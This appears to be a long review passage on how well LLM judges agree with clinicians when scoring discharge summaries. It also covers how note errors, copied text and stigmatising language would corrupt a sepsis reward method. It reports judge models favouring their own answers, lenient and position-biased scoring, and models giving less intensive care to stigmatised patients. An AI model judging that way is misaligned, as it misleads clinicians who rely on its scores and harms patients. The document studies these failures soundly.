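The Wisconsin judge filled in the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, or PDSQI-9, a questionnaire for grading the summaries that language models write from patient records. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced it. Eight of its nine attributes have a scale from 1 to 5. They cover whether the summary cites its sources, synthesizes information instead of listing it, and is accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible and succinct. The ninth is a yes-or-no check for stigmatizing language.

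GPT-4o and two smaller models wrote 200 summaries, each covering three to five earlier visits, for a doctor about to see the patient. Seven physicians from various specialties graded them, though not every physician graded every summary. Croxford and colleagues used 160 summaries to develop their judges and kept 40 for the test. Like the physicians, each judge received the notes, the summary, the questionnaire and the specialty of the doctor who would read the summary. The researchers ran each judge seven times and compared its median score with the physicians' median.

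OpenAI's o3-mini agreed most closely with the physicians, with an intraclass correlation of 0.818 (95% interval 0.772 to 0.854) and a median difference of zero between its scores and theirs. It took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes. Replacing one physician with the judge did not significantly change the panel's reliability. On a second task, with 31 summaries of patients' active problems, the correlation was 0.710. *npj Digital Medicine* later published the study as *Evaluating clinical AI summaries with large language models as judges*.

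Adding graded examples to the prompt had mixed effects. Five examples lowered GPT-4o's correlation from 0.730 to 0.698 and raised o3-mini's from 0.803 to 0.818, a gain that could easily be chance. One example reduced the correlation of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.332 to almost zero, but training that model on the physicians' scores raised its correlation to 0.560.

### What the correlation leaves out

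The 0.818 is the consistency form of the intraclass correlation, which ignores a constant difference between raters' scores. The median difference of zero also doesn't show how often o3-mini scored higher than the physicians. The middle half of the differences ran from 0 to +1, so at least a quarter of o3-mini's scores were a point or more above the physicians'. Croxford and colleagues say its scores typically matched the physicians' or exceeded them by one point.

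Another judge in the same study shows the problem more clearly. The table includes Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that falls when one rater consistently gives higher scores than another.

| Judge | Intraclass correlation | Gwet's coefficient | Krippendorff's alpha | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, five examples | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.677 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.730 | 0.771 | 0.574 | 0 |
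| Mixtral 8×22B, no examples | 0.733 | 0.763 | 0.429 | +1 |

Mixtral typically scored summaries a point too high, while GPT-4o did not. The first two statistics are nearly the same for both models, and only alpha differs widely.

The 0.818 is also the reliability of an average of ratings. If that average combines the physicians' median with the judge's, as the paper's description suggests, the reliability of a single set of ratings is 0.818/(2 − 0.818), or about 0.69, which is close to o3-mini's alpha.

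The calculation seems to have pooled the attributes as well, since the narrow interval fits about 320 scores (eight attributes for each of 40 summaries). Pooling can raise the correlation. If the judge and the physicians both rate most summaries as easy to understand but poorly synthesized, that counts as agreement but doesn't help anyone decide which summary is better.

### Six judges and three kinds of task in Essen

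Pakull and colleagues tested six open-weight models that a hospital can run on its own computers, because European data protection law restricts sending patient information to outside companies. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, two versions of Qwen3-235B (one of which reasons at length before answering), Qwen3-Next-80B, Mistral's Magistral-Small and Google's medical model MedGemma-27B. All the texts were in German, and clinicians had already rated them in earlier studies.

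The judges had to score a text on one criterion, choose the better of two texts, or determine whether a text contained an error. The table gives Gwet's coefficient for each kind of text. The ranges cover all judges and prompts, with the criteria pooled.

| Texts | Task | Agreement among experts | Judges' agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 105 radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Score seven criteria adapted from the PDSQI-9 | 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
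| 97 summaries of nursing records | Score ten such criteria | 0.80 (criteria scored 1 to 5) | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a clinician and one by Qwen3-235B | Choose the better one on five criteria | 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| 710 sections of letters explaining treatment advice to cancer patients | Find major or critical errors | 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.88 |

The results for the two scoring tasks look much like Wisconsin's, but agreement varied between criteria. For the report summaries, the judges' succinctness scores differed from the experts' by 1.05 to 1.40 points on average. For the nursing summaries, the differences were 0.31 to 0.65 points, which met the standard set by the experts' disagreement with each other. GPT-OSS-120B met that standard for the usefulness and organization of the report summaries. A hospital therefore can't assume that a judge that scores succinctness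 well in one kind of document will do so in another.

The judges did worst at comparing discharge summaries. Their agreement with the experts on which summary was more complete ranged from −0.06 to 0.39, while the experts reached 0.51 among themselves. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 35 pairs, but another study found a similar weakness. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians compared discharge notes, and any two of them chose the same note 62% to 74% of the time. A Qwen judge agreed with them only 46% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

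It's unclear whether the difficulty lies in comparing texts or in discharge summaries themselves, because Pakull and colleagues never gave the judges the same texts in two formats.

### Where the experts were unanimous

Pakull and colleagues also sorted the items by how strongly the experts agreed, and report that the judges' scores diverged most from the experts' where the experts were unanimous. This finding depends heavily on the statistic used. It would be worrying if it held, since those should be the easiest cases.

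The paper compares the judge's scores with the experts' using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions of scores to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If four experts all give a summary a 4 and the judge gives it a 5, the divergence is 1. If the experts instead give 3, 4, 4 and 5, the judge's 5 produces a divergence of about 0.55, although it is still one point above their median. The measure is therefore stricter where experts agree, as the paper acknowledges.

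By simpler measures, the judges did somewhat better when the experts agreed more. Their average error in points fell slightly, and in the comparisons of discharge summaries their accuracy rose sharply between low and medium agreement. But their errors were not limited to cases where clinicians disagreed. They often missed scores on which every expert agreed, though usually by no more than they missed the others.

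### Order and authorship

Pakull and colleagues tested whether order mattered by showing the judges each pair of discharge summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time. The judges changed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases, depending on the model. When the clinician's summary moved from first place to second, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 54% to 30%. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell only from 50% to 48%, but both figures are close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

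The paper also reports that every judge favored the model-written summary more often than the experts did. The experts preferred the clinician's text in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, with the rest ties. GPT-OSS-120B, even with example judgments in its prompt, preferred the model's text in 33.7% and never called a tie. Pakull and colleagues attribute the judges' bias to surface features typical of model-written text. Qwen3-235B wrote the summaries, but other judges chose them against the experts' preference more readily than it did, so a judge recognizing its own work cannot be the main explanation.

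Some of this shift would happen without any preference for model-written text, because when experts favour one side in 85% of comparisons, random mistakes will mostly move votes to the other side. The paper's separate test of authorship has a similar weakness. When the order changed, MedGemma switched to the model's summary in 32% of cases and to the clinician's in 2%. But a judge that favoured the first text would also switch to the model's summary when the clinician's moved to second place.

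The evidence for such a preference is clearer outside medicine. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes an early judging method called G-Eval. With GPT-4 as the judge, G-Eval scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher than human-written ones even when human annotators preferred the human-written ones.

### Prompts and random seeds

In the Essen study, Pakull and colleagues gave the models the detailed rules that earlier studies had used to train the human raters. On the scoring tasks, this increased the average error of all six models. The researchers suggest that the rules overrode the meanings the models had already learned for words such as "accurate" and "thorough", but they did not test this explanation.

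Example judgments worked better, but not for every model and task. They reduced scoring errors for three models, including GPT-OSS-120B, and made all six more accurate at comparing discharge summaries. When the models looked for errors in patient letters, the examples raised the share that Qwen3-Next found by 16.7 percentage points but lowered the share that the non-reasoning Qwen3-235B found by 14.8 points. No prompt improved any model on all three kinds of task. A majority vote of three models was no more reliable than a single good judge.

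Repeating the same prompt could also change the score. Each judge ran three times with different random seeds. On the scoring tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's scores had a standard deviation of 0.29 points, about ten times Qwen3-Next's. Yet GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent judge at finding errors, so stability on one task did not predict stability on another.

### Replacing the experts with a judge

In the paper's most practical test, Pakull and colleagues checked which conclusions would have changed if a judge had replaced the expert panel. For each kind of task, they picked a judge and prompt that had agreed well with the experts on the same texts, so the test somewhat favours the judges.

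| Task | Judge and prompt | Effect of replacing the experts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | GPT-OSS-120B with examples | 57.2% of ratings changed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Comparing | GPT-OSS-120B with examples | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Finding errors | Qwen3-235B (non-reasoning) with rules | 10% of major or critical errors missed | 5% to 18% |

The 57.2% may be less bad than it sounds, because it counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5. The paper also doesn't report how many ratings would have changed if one clinician had replaced the panel, though it would probably not be a small number. On the report summaries, the human standard was itself an average error of 0.53 points.

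The missed errors are harder to excuse because the experts considered them serious. The chosen judge missed fewer of them than any other judge, while MedGemma with the same rules missed 87%. But the chosen judge raised many false alarms, so its overall agreement with the oncologists was the lowest of any judge, at 0.52. It might still help decide which letters a clinician should check first.

GPT-OSS-120B's scoring errors were systematic. On the report summaries, it rated succinctness an average of 1.31 points higher than the experts did. The table shows its average difference from the experts on criteria with results for both kinds of summary.

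| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Organized | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The inflated accuracy scores are the most dangerous of these differences, because a reader may trust a summary that experts would have marked down. No single correction would fix all the scores, because the direction of the difference depends on the criterion and, for usefulness, also on the type of document.

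### High agreement with errors in one direction

An invented example shows how a judge can agree well with experts and still be misleading. A panel of experts and two judges score the same ten summaries, and the hospital accepts any summary that gets a 4 or a 5. The table uses the weighted form of Gwet's coefficient and the same form of intraclass correlation as the Wisconsin study.

| Rater | Scores for the ten summaries | Exact matches | Median difference | Gwet's coefficient | Intraclass correlation | Accepted |
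|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | – | – | – | – | 5 |
| Judge A | 2, 4, 2, 3, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 6 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 5 |
| Judge B | 2, 4, 4, 4, 3, 5, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 6 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 8 |

Each judge misscores four summaries by one point. Judge A scores two too high and two too low, while Judge B scores all four too high. Judge B has the better statistics but accepts eight summaries instead of five.

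The weighted coefficient stays high despite small disagreements because, on a five-point scale, it gives a one-point miss about 94% of the credit for an exact match. If the experts gave every summary a 4 and a judge gave every one a 5, the two would never agree, but the coefficient would be 0.88, a value usually labeled "almost perfect" agreement.

Pooling criteria can also hide errors. A judge that rates succinctness a point too high and thoroughness a point too low has an average error of zero across the two. The Wisconsin and Essen results are compatible, because Croxford and colleagues showed that o3-mini's scores rose and fell with the physicians', while Pakull and colleagues showed how often a judge's score or choice differed from the clinicians'. The studies also used different models, languages and documents, so o3-mini may have been a better judge than the Essen models.

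When a judge's scores are used as rewards in GRPO, any points it adds equally to every answer cancel out. But a judge that scores succinctness leniently and thoroughness strictly will tend to reward a model for writing more.

### What carries over to CN-PR

CN-PR also uses GPT-OSS-120B, so the Essen results are a reason to check CN-PR's scores for errors in one direction. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, gives another reason. It compared possible judges on 6,853 items in which physicians had decided whether an answer met a criterion. GPT-OSS-120B matched the physicians' consensus 81.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5. But GPT-OSS-120B was more lenient, identifying only 67.9% of the criteria that physicians marked as unmet, while GPT-5 identified 81.9%.

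The Essen figures do not apply to CN-PR's scorer, which reads English summaries and scores the patient's course. That score depends largely on facts such as death or new dialysis, whereas whether a text is succinct is much more a matter of taste. In Tan and colleagues' own tests, the scorer's ratings were largely repeatable and agreed with clinicians' ratings about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

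Those agreement figures don't show whether the mismatched scores were mostly too high or too low. Raising every patient's score by the same amount would preserve CN-PR's ranking, except that scores stop at 5. A lenient scorer would therefore turn some 4s into 5s and create more ties, which CN-PR discards. The damage would be worse if the leniency varied with the patient's illness or the doctor's writing style.

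### Newer and closed models

Neither study covers the closed models released in 2026. Other researchers have tested several of them, mostly on answers to medical questions rather than on clinical notes.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 as judges on five sets of clinical reasoning answers that physicians had scored. On three sets, the best of the three models agreed with physicians as closely as physicians agreed with one another, but no model did so on all five. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with the physicians on 68% of answers, GPT-5 on 30% and Claude on 28%. The direction of a judge's errors again depended on the task. Claude was much harsher than physicians on one set of published cases, with an average score of 71% against their 88%, but slightly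 more generous on emergency cases.

Agreement also varied by criterion in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye patients' questions. The judge agreed with a senior ophthalmologist more closely than a trainee did on accuracy (kappa 0.79 versus 0.66), but less closely on completeness (0.44 versus 0.57). In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), GPT-5.4 performed in the upper range of the human raters when rating how well people communicated.

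German does not in itself seem to be an obstacle to agreement between LLM judges and clinicians. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine models mark short exam-style answers as correct or incorrect. On a core set of 200 questions, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, while individual physicians averaged 0.709 with the consensus of the others. The answers were much shorter than a discharge summary, and each question came with a reference answer.

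Gemini 3 Flash never used the option to abstain. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. If a judge always gives a verdict, its output doesn't show which cases would have led a clinician to ask for another opinion.

Newer models also had difficulty comparing answers. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 physicians to compare four AI systems' answers to questions that doctors had asked in practice. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 made the same comparisons. They generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. On a scale from −1 (reversed ranking) to 1 (identical ranking), agreement with the physicians averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. The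 physicians were an imperfect standard, since their weighted kappa with one another was at most 0.38.

GPT-5.5's low score came partly from favouring its own answers. Studies disagree about how common this is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 doctors' questions and then rank all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in their three judges.

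One study asked for rankings and the other for scores, which may explain the difference. When Ansari and colleagues looked at scores instead, the pattern of self-preference largely did not hold. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. But Philipp and colleagues found self-preference without rankings in four of the five models they tested for it.

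The judges in the ranking study also ranked longer answers higher. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher, even after adjusting for which model wrote it. Physician review of those answers is incomplete, so the longer ones may have ranked higher partly because they were better.

### A narrow task with the evidence supplied

The strongest agreement came from a study that gave the judge a much simpler task. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges between 112 Mayo Clinic surgical patients and a virtual assistant. The judge first decided whether the patient's question was within the assistant's scope. For questions in scope, it then decided whether the answer was correct and safe. For the rest, it decided whether the assistant had properly declined to answer. Each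 exchange therefore fell into one of four categories.

The researchers gave the judge worked examples, approved clinical guidance to check the answers against, and rules for borderline cases that they had refined on 132 simulated questions. It chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, for a kappa of 0.852. It rejected 50 answers that the physicians had accepted and accepted 35 that they had rejected. These errors largely offset each other, so its estimate of the assistant's overall accuracy was 71.1%, close to the physicians' 72.2%.

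Even with a clear task, the Mayo judge wrongly accepted 35 answers, 9.8% of those the physicians had rejected. The best Essen judge missed about the same share of serious errors. The Mayo judge raised far fewer false alarms than the Essen judge, rejecting only 5.4% of the answers that the physicians had accepted. The Mayo judge and the assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may make some of the same mistakes, and the researchers did not test a judge from another model family.

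Grading a whole discharge summary leaves much more to the judge's discretion, and a judge can be too lenient even when a label is fairly clear. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), "Strong" meant that a chatbot's handling of a conversation about cancer treatment met the rubric's requirements. A GPT-5-mini judge gave that label to 61 of 88 conversations, while medically trained reviewers settled on it for 42.

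## Errors and bias already in the notes

Even if a language model read every discharge summary as well as a clinician, it would give some wrong scores because the summaries themselves contain mistakes. The CN-PR scorer gets only the summary and a short header, so it can't check a sentence against the drug chart. The method's main protection is relevance weighting, which gives less influence to summaries that contain little about sepsis treatment. The weights help somewhat. When Tan and colleagues removed them, the reward's correlation with organ-support-free days fell from 0.48 to 0.44. But a summary that describes fluids and vasopressors at length can still be wrong about them.

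### Copied text

Doctors and nurses fill much of the record by copying from earlier notes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed all 104 million notes that staff at the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Of the 33 billion words, 50.1% were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Slightly more than half of the duplicated text came from the same author's earlier writing. The method misses paraphrases but counts template wording that several authors share.

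Much of this copying does no harm, since an allergy is still true the next day, but copied text can become wrong when the patient's condition changes. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, checked the copied passages in 173 trainee doctors' notes from an intensive care unit in Oregon against drug records, orders and scan reports. They found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Of the errors, 61% were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving, 28% contradicted the record, and 11% were out of date. One note still described an improving oxygen measurement and a plan to stop dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. The measurement had since worsened, and the doctors had restarted the drug.

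A single reviewer did all the checking and looked only at copied text, so the study can't show that copying produces more errors than typing. Notes with a larger share of copied text tended to have more outdated statements, but the correlation was weak (0.22). The study also looked at daily notes, and the doctor who draws on them to write the discharge summary may correct some of their errors.

Suppose a patient recovers fully, but her summary still includes a sentence about severe weakness from her second week, and the model gives her a 4 instead of a 5. She should have tied with another patient who scored 5, and CN-PR would not have compared them. Instead, she counts as the worse of the two, and training lowers the reward for every dose she received unless the minimum score gap excludes the pair. Relevance weighting doesn't catch the mistake, because the rest of her summary describes her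 shock in detail. The header would help only if the outdated sentence were about dialysis.

Random mistakes of this kind partly cancel out over thousands of patients. But Grattan and colleagues found that outdated statements became somewhat more common the longer a patient had been in hospital. Researchers call such an error *differential* because its rate depends on the patient. Collecting more records doesn't remove it.

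Repeated sentences are easy to find. *CARE* (2026), which tests a safety check for medical summaries, found that 19.9% of sentences in its source notes repeated earlier text from the same admission. In *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated repeated text from new text before giving notes to a ventilation policy, and the policy's estimated value rose. The notes in that study were part of the patient's state and the reward came from oxygen levels and ventilator settings, so an outdated sentence could mislead the policy without corrupting its reward. *From Sentiment to Signal* suggests giving heavily duplicated notes less weight or refusing to score them. That would reduce the damage, but finding out whether a repeated statement is true still requires checking the chart.

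### Words that judge the patient

Notes also contain judgments about patients, more often for some patients than for others. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, trained a classifier on 6,818 hand-labelled sentences to detect when words such as "noncompliant", "agitated" and "refused" described a patient negatively. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, searched for terms that professional guidelines advise against. A later study, *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, looked for any wording that cast doubt on the patient's account.

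| Study | Notes | How common the language was | Black patients compared with White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 40,113 history and physical notes, Chicago | 8.2% of patients | 2.54 times the odds (95% interval 1.99 to 3.24) |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | 48,651 admission notes from one academic hospital | 2.5% of notes | 0.67 percentage points more (0.15 to 1.18) |
| *Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* | 54,936 admission notes | 71.0% of notes | Significantly more likely |

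The frequencies vary widely because the studies counted different things, but the racial difference is in the same direction in all three. In the study by Himmelstein and colleagues, the difference was larger among patients with diabetes and among those with a substance use disorder, at about 2 percentage points in each group.

Negative language in notes varies with diagnosis and social circumstances as well as race. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* (Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues, 2026) returned to the Chicago data and found negative descriptors in 15% of notes about patients with sickle cell disease, 14% of notes about patients with opioid use disorder, and 7% of notes about Black patients without sickle cell disease. The rate was 3% for patients who were not Black and did not have sickle cell disease, opioid use disorder or chronic pain. In a New York-style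 public safety-net system, *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* found such language most often in notes about patients who were homeless, used drugs or alcohol, or had several illnesses. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* found that Black patients had higher odds of both stigmatising language and language that respected their autonomy.

Some of these words are accurate. A patient may really have refused a drug, though Sun and colleagues point out that cost or distrust is often the reason for what doctors call noncompliance. Accurate or not, the wording matters for a reward if it changes a model's judgment when the medical facts stay the same.

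In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether stigmatising language changes the treatment that models choose. They wrote neutral cases about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then changed only the wording. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became a sentence in which the patient "is insisting" on it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment options, which the researchers scored from 0 for the most dismissive to 100 for the most comprehensive. All nine shifted towards less intensive care. A single stigmatising sentence was enough for a significant change, and more sentences had a larger effect. Longer reasoning reduced the shift but didn't remove it. Having the model first rewrite the case in neutral language was less effective. Because the facts were identical, the wording alone caused the change,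 though the most intensive option isn't always the best care.

In that experiment, the patient's name, age, gender and race mattered much less than the wording. Other tests have found clear effects from demographic details alone. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, with 32 demographic versions of each. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, the odds that ten models would recommend a mental health assessment were about 1.5 times as high when the patient had a low income.

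Newer models still respond to such demographic details. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit based on dental X-rays, adding these details changed the treatment plan in 2.0% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.0% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's stated confidence changed in 45.6% of comparisons. A method that weights patients by a model's confidence could therefore give some groups more influence than others, even if the scores themselves were fair.

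These experiments tested treatment recommendations rather than scores for a completed hospital stay, so the size and direction of any effect on CN-PR are uncertain. A scorer might rate a "noncompliant" patient's recovery lower, or it might attribute a poor outcome to the patient and rate the treatment higher. Relevance weighting wouldn't correct either error, because the wording doesn't change how much information about sepsis the summary contains.

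The reward network doesn't receive the patient's race, but it can pick up the bias through readings that correlate with race. Patients with sickle cell disease, for instance, have low haemoglobin. If their scores are half a point too low, the network may learn to give lower rewards to patients with low haemoglobin. That might not alter the policy much, because lowering the reward equally for every dose leaves the best dose unchanged. But if doctors also tended to give these patients less fluid, the network could attribute the lower scores to the small fluid volumes, and the policy could learn to favour larger ones.

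Researchers could measure the problem by replacing judgmental phrases in a sample of summaries with neutral ones, or by changing the demographic details, and scoring both versions. They should also score some unchanged summaries twice to check that any shift in score is larger than the model's ordinary variation or consistently goes in the same direction.

### What the writer leaves out

The record has to satisfy billing and legal rules as well as inform the next doctor. One surgeon in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, a 2026 study based on observation and interviews, defined a good note as "one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" Such rules encourage doctors to document examinations and procedures in detail, but give them less reason to explain that a treatment was late or made the patient worse. The people writing the summary are also often the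 ones who chose that treatment.

Comparing summaries with the full record can reveal omissions, but the record is incomplete too. Genovese and colleagues describe VeriFact, a system that checks a summary's account of the hospital stay against the patient's other notes. Its developers tested it on 100 patients, and three clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling the statements by hand. VeriFact often marked sentences by human doctors as unsupported, partly because the doctors included true information that nobody had written down earlier.

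*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of newborn intensive care, makes a more detailed comparison by using a language model to check summaries written by doctors and by AI against the full chart, item by item. The model separates omissions from unsupported statements and contradictions. A sepsis study could also test whether doctors more often omit complications that their treatment may have caused than other complications of similar severity. If they do, saving space does not fully explain the omissions.

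In CN-PR, such omissions would matter most for patients who died, because they can make a potentially modifiable death (scored 1) look inevitable (scored 2). Suppose antibiotics arrived six hours late and the patient died four days later. If the summary mentions only overwhelming infection and organ failure, the model will probably give a 2. With the delay included, it might have given a 1. The omission raises the score, so training treats the doses in that stay more favourably.

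Relevance weighting would reduce the influence of a summary that barely mentioned blood pressure or vasopressors, but it wouldn't catch one that described the shock fully except for a single bad decision. For survivors, the score depends more on their condition at discharge, so leaving out the cause of a complication distorts the score less than leaving out the complication itself.

### Summaries drafted by language models

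Hospitals have begun using language models to write the summaries as well. The news article *Researchers* (Healthcare Innovation, 2025) describes a study by Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, in which 22 physicians compared model-written and doctor-written summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which. They rated the two about equally overall. The model's summaries were more concise and coherent but contained more omissions and inaccuracies. Invented facts were about equally common in both. The stays lasted only three to six days, so the results may not hold for long, complicated stays in intensive care.

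In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch hospital tested a tool built into its record system that generates discharge summaries. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, each with one by the model and one by a doctor. They scored the model's summaries lower for completeness and higher for conciseness, while correctness and total scores were similar. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

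AI drafting can also reduce copied text, an older problem in clinical notes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less of it when emergency departments used software that drafts notes from the conversation with the patient. The study did not check whether the notes were accurate.

When a model-written note enters the record, the next model may read it. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested the effect of this on 300 older hospital records. One model summarized the earlier notes, the researchers inserted the summaries into the record, and another model wrote the account of the hospital stay. When the summaries made up half the record, the account's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5, than with the same amount of copied human text. The effect was modest, at about half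 the normal variation between runs. Rewording the copied human notes with a model had no effect, so the content of the AI summaries caused the drop, not their style.

The researchers then inserted a cautious mention of a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record. The main model repeated it in its own account in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis commonly occurs with the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it doesn't. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. When the models repeated the diagnosis, they almost always presented it as a possibility, and standard measures of text quality didn't detect the change. A clinician reviewed 24 of the insertions and judged only 14 to be unsupported. Seven of those 14 appeared in the new account, and five of the seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

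If such a summary went to the CN-PR scorer, the mention of a possible new heart condition could lower the score from 5 to 4. Relevance weighting wouldn't help if the draft also described the patient's shock fluently. The scorer might also make the same mistakes as the drafting model, especially if the hospital used the same model for both. LLM judges' bias toward model-written text could also raise the scores of AI drafts in general.

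CN-PR's records date from 2008 to 2019, so this loop doesn't affect its published results. It would affect a hospital that retrained the method on recent records. Suppose 60 of 100 survivors used to score 5 and 40 scored 4, for an average of 4.6. The hospital introduces AI drafting, and the drafts leave out a lasting complication in 10 of the 40. Those 10 now score 5, which raises the average to 4.7, although the patients are no better off. If doctors also began giving less fluid that year, the higher scores could train the reward network to reward lower doses. The hospital could guard against this by recording which summaries a model had drafted, keeping the draft and the doctor's edits, and checking a sample of both against the chart.

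### Patients without a usable summary

A method that learns from summaries leaves out patients without one. Tan and colleagues don't report how many patients they excluded for lacking a summary within 14 days of intensive care. The 5,224 stays they later removed had summaries but lacked other data needed for the analysis.

The 14-day limit probably excludes some well-documented patients too. Someone who spends three weeks recovering on a ward would usually get a summary too late to be included, even if the notes were excellent. The requirement of at least 12 hours in intensive care also removes patients who die soon after arriving, and these would include some of the clearest cases for a score of 1.

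Leaving out slow recoveries could hide harm. Suppose doctors give 100 survivors a large volume of fluid and 100 similar survivors a small volume. Twenty patients in the first group and five in the second have slow, difficult recoveries and deserve a score of 3, while everyone else deserves a 5. The true averages are 4.6 and 4.9. If all 25 slow recoveries are left out because they fall outside the 14-day limit, both averages become 5.0, and the data no longer show that the larger volume was worse.

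Relevance weighting can't restore these patients, and it can reduce the influence of others whose notes contain little detail. Tan and colleagues found similar average relevance at every score, which suggests the weighting doesn't systematically favour patients who did well. They don't report whether average relevance varied by race, language or hospital ward.

Researchers can check for this kind of selection because the hospital's tables include patients without summaries. They could compare patients with and without summaries by age, illness severity, treatment and death rate. The trained reward network needs only readings and doses, so they could also calculate rewards for the excluded patients and test whether those rewards still track recovery.

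## Correcting for label error with a sample of expert labels

Few research groups can pay clinicians to score 25,000 discharge summaries, but many could have a few hundred scored. If researchers choose those summaries at random, the clinicians' scores show how far the language model's errors shift a result, and statistical methods can remove much of that shift. These methods work well for averages but are much harder to apply to a learned reward.

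### How often LLM labels change a conclusion

The largest study of this problem, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. The researchers collected 13 million labels from 18 models, using at least five prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis was that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, for example in Conservative manifestos than in Labour ones. They ran every test with human labels and again with each set of LLM labels, and counted how often the conclusion changed. They call any wrong conclusion caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings "LLM hacking", whether or not it was intentional.

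| Source of labels | Wrong conclusions overall | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

A false difference is a statistically significant difference that does not appear in the human labels. The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference.

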